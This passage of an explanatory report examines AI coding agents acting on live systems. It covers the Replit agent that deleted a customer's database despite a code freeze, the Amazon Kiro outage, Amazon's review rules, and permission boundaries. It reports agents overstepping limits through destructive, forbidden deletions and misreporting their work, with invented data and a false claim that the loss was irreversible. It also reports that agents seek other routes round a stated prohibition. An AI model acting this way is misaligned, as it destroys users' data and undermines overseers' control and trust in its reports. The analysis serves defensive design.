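GitHub's post gives no counts to support this, and GitHub sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in persuading projects to accept agents' work. A change that works when an agent tries it may still fail a maintainer's review, as METR found with code that had passed its tests. The 80 per cent rule measures how much code the tests run, not whether they check for the right result. The contributor agreement shows a person took part at some point, but not that they read the change, and it will become a weaker test as agents get better at using browsers.

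The checks also cost the project money. AutoGPT's most thorough review uses eight agents and runs the whole application. It is so expensive that the team reserves it for very small and very large pull requests, and a volunteer project might not be able to afford it.

AutoGPT's main problem now is changes that work but don't fit the project's plans. Stricter tests can't solve this, because somebody has to decide what the project should become. Tindle advises maintainers that they needn't accept a working change, since they will have to maintain it forever. They can close the pull request and build their own version, crediting the contributor as a co-author where appropriate.

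By then, the agent has already done the work and a maintainer has had to look at it. Tindle also suggests that projects can ask contributors to talk to them first, or accept only bug reports, as the database project SQLite does. A maintainer can then decline an idea before an agent writes any code.

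## Replit and Amazon: agents with the power to change live systems

An open-source maintainer can refuse an agent's change because it arrives as a pull request. An agent with access to a running product can delete records or rebuild servers without opening one, so control over merges doesn't prevent the damage. Only the agent's instructions and the limits on its account can stop it. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a customer's live database. That December, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was involved in an outage of one of the company's cloud services.

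### The deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people building software businesses. He was using Replit's agent to build an app for browsing a database of business contacts, and both the app and the database were on Replit, according to the Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent's appeal was that a founder could have a working prototype within days.

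Lemkin declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change any code without his permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). After about nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database anyway. Dhaka Stream reports that the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

The code freeze instruction had failed before, and Lemkin complained in a post reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* that Replit was "constantly ignoring code freezes". The same post says that he and the agent had rewritten the app's core pages that day, so the freeze was either very recent or not strictly kept. That may have made it less clear what the agent could still change, but no reasonable reading of the freeze would have allowed it to delete the database.

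Lemkin accused the agent of inventing reports and user data to hide the damage. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and had ignored an instruction to show him every proposed change first, according to screenshots described by SFist (2025). Those replies are poor evidence of why it deleted the data, because a language model asked to explain its actions generates a plausible explanation instead of retrieving a record of what happened.

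The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. In fact, Replit had backups, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said a customer could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described this rollback, which covers the database as well as the code. Replit recovered Lemkin's data, but a customer who believed the agent might have given up on recovering it.

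A rollback also discards every change made after the checkpoint. If the invoice shop restored last night's version, it would recover its old invoices but lose any orders customers placed that morning.

### What Replit separated

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and making rollback safer, according to Geeks Around Globe. The agent can then build and test the app on a development copy while customers use the live database, so if it deletes the wrong table, it affects only the copy.

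The separation protects the live data only if the agent has no other way to reach it. Some changes, such as a new column for the invoice date, eventually have to reach the live database, where a faulty change can damage data. The separation gives the team a place to check such changes before they take effect.

One more human approval probably would not have saved Lemkin's database. He had already required the agent to ask him, and it didn't. An instruction to get a second person's approval would also have depended on the agent obeying it. The platform could have enforced the approval by pausing the agent until Lemkin clicked "yes", but then he would have had to recognise the command as dangerous, which most of Anthropic's testers failed to do. Lemkin also seems to have believed the agent's false claim about recovery, so he might have believed a reassuring description of the command too. Separate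 databases would have protected the data even if he had approved the command.

### Kiro and the December outage

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending was interrupted for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon publicly blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

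| Question | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervention | An engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
| Who had to approve the change? | The agent had its operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve | By default, Kiro asks its user before it acts |
| Could it have happened without AI? | A senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable" once engineers let the AI act alone | Yes, with any developer tool or manual action |
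| Was there a second AI-related outage? | Yes, involving the older assistant Amazon Q Developer | It had no impact on a "customer facing AWS service" |

The last disagreement is partly about wording. Amazon told the newspaper that user error was the cause "in both instances", conceding that there was a second incident. A day later, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false" in its published reply. Both statements can be true if the second incident affected only internal systems.

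The accounts of the December outage are also largely compatible. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro was involved, but calls this a "coincidence". Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, and that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion. But people and agents don't use broad permissions in the same way. AWS warns in its security guidance that developers' credentials often carry broad permissions because human judgement is a safeguard, and that an agent using those credentials works without that judgement.

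In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it, even without an attacker's influence. The Financial Times' sources gave a very similar account of Kiro. The excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent's known tendency toward destructive solutions made it more likely.

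Both sides also had reasons to tell the story as they did. Amazon sells Kiro, so it would rather blame a setting than the product. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and some Amazon employees it interviewed were sceptical of AI tools.

A second person's approval might well have prevented this outage, since deleting a live environment is a rare and conspicuous step and a colleague would have had good reason to object. Amazon told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but did not say whether it asked in this case. If it did, the engineer must have approved the deletion, so one human approval had already failed. If the engineer had turned the requests off, nobody had a chance to refuse. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the outage in either case.

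### The retail outages in March

Three months later, Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In the worst, on 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The reference was deleted before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for.

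Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The newsletter Last Week in AWS gave little weight to the distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice. The deletion from the document doesn't settle who is right, because Amazon may have removed either an embarrassing finding or an early guess that turned out to be wrong.

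If Amazon's account is correct, the March case differs from the other two because a person made the harmful change and the AI only gave advice. A rule requiring human consent for agents' actions would not have applied. A second engineer could have stopped the change, but only by knowing that the wiki was out of date or by checking the advice against the system itself. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Limiting how much of the site one change can affect would reduce the damage even when the author and the reviewer are both wrong.

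### Which sign-off rules followed

News coverage often conflates three separate rules. Amazon announced the first, denied the second and, according to press reports of internal documents, introduced the third.

| Rule | Whom or what it covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review for access to live systems | AWS, after the December outage | Amazon announced it as mandatory and gave no end date |
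| A senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes | Junior and mid-level engineers in the retail business | Reported in March 2026; Amazon says it introduced no such requirement |
| Two reviews and formal documentation for each change | About 335 critical retail systems | A temporary 90-day measure, due to end around June 2026 |

The Stack notes that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer under its peer-review rule or whether the rule concerns access for agents. Reviewing access is also different from reviewing changes, because a colleague might approve an engineer's access and never see what the engineer's agent does with it.

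The senior sign-off rule is the best known and the least certain. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for Amazon's e-commerce technology, described it in an email to staff. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. Without the full email, outsiders can't tell whether Amazon dropped a proposal, the press misread the email, or the denial relies on a narrow definition of a new requirement.

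The denial is compatible with the two-review rule, which depended on the system being changed, whether or not anyone had used AI. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes the rule as part of a "code safety reset" for systems that directly affect shoppers. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says these systems include ordering and payments, and that the reset was meant to add "controlled friction" while Amazon built longer-term safeguards. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it ended the reset on time or extended it.

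The reset may mostly have enforced an existing rule. OpenClaw AI, a much weaker source than the newspapers, says two-person review was already Amazon's policy but engineers were bypassing it, especially for quick AI-assisted changes. If so, Amazon lacked a system that blocked changes without the second review, and announcing the requirement again would have done little.

Pressure to use AI may also have made it harder to keep such a rule. The Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) later told engineers that counts of AI use and code changes were "deeply flawed" and could do harm as targets. Terkowitz recommends measuring long-term outcomes instead, but also says the counts have so far correlated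 well with the results that matter. Judging engineers by outages rather than by the number of changes they make would give them a reason to ask for a second review instead of avoiding it.

### A veto in words and a veto in permissions

Lemkin's freeze was a veto given as an instruction, so it could work only if the agent obeyed. Bashi's research-only brief failed in the same way. When a veto is enforced through permissions, the system blocks the action even if the agent misunderstands or ignores the rule.

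AWS recommends designing permissions on the assumption that an agent may use every one it has. A team should therefore ask how much damage the agent could do if it went beyond its task, as well as what it needs for the task. One way to limit the damage is a permission boundary, a cap that a security team places on a role:

actions the agent can take = actions the role allows ∩ actions the boundary allows

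The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if it is on both lists. Suppose the invoice shop's agent has a role that allows it to read, edit and delete invoices, but the boundary allows only reading and editing. The agent can't delete an invoice, even if it concludes that deletion is the best way to fix the dates. The boundary applies even if developers ignore advice to choose a narrow role for the agent.

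AWS can label requests that agents send through its managed servers, so a team can block an agent from deleting something but let the engineer who shares its role delete it. But an agent that can run ordinary commands on the engineer's computer can send requests without that label. To restrict those requests, the team has to limit the role itself or give the agent a separate one.

Brandwine says that telling an agent it lacks permission to delete a database doesn't help, because the agent looks for another way to delete it. A team that blocks one destructive command therefore has to consider what else the agent could do with its remaining permissions. Amazon got "dramatically better results" by explaining why the action was forbidden and telling the agent not to disrupt the live system. Explanations and instructions like these reduce how often an agent attempts something harmful, but Brandwine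 gives no figures, and even a rare attempt can destroy a database if the agent's permissions allow it.

According to Brandwine, by June 2026 every agent at Amazon had its own identity, and the logs recorded that an agent had acted on behalf of a named person. Previously, employees told the Financial Times, an AI tool was treated as an extension of its operator. Amazon also sets a maximum level of access for each agent, prohibits some destructive actions, and generates narrower permissions for each task. The Next Web adds that none of these measures is foolproof.

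If the shop's website fails at night, an agent that can only read the live system can find the fault but can't repair it. That is the best argument for giving agents more power, and it probably explains why the engineers let Kiro try to resolve the issue alone. Temporary permissions are a compromise. AWS describes credentials that expire and cover only what one operation requires, so an agent could restart a failed server but not delete it.

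Brandwine doubts that asking people to approve every action would be safer, because he expects approval fatigue to set in quickly. A team can ask for far fewer approvals if the agent can't take most destructive actions. The invoice shop could let its agent edit templates freely but not delete invoices, and require a colleague's approval for the rare job that involves deleting one.
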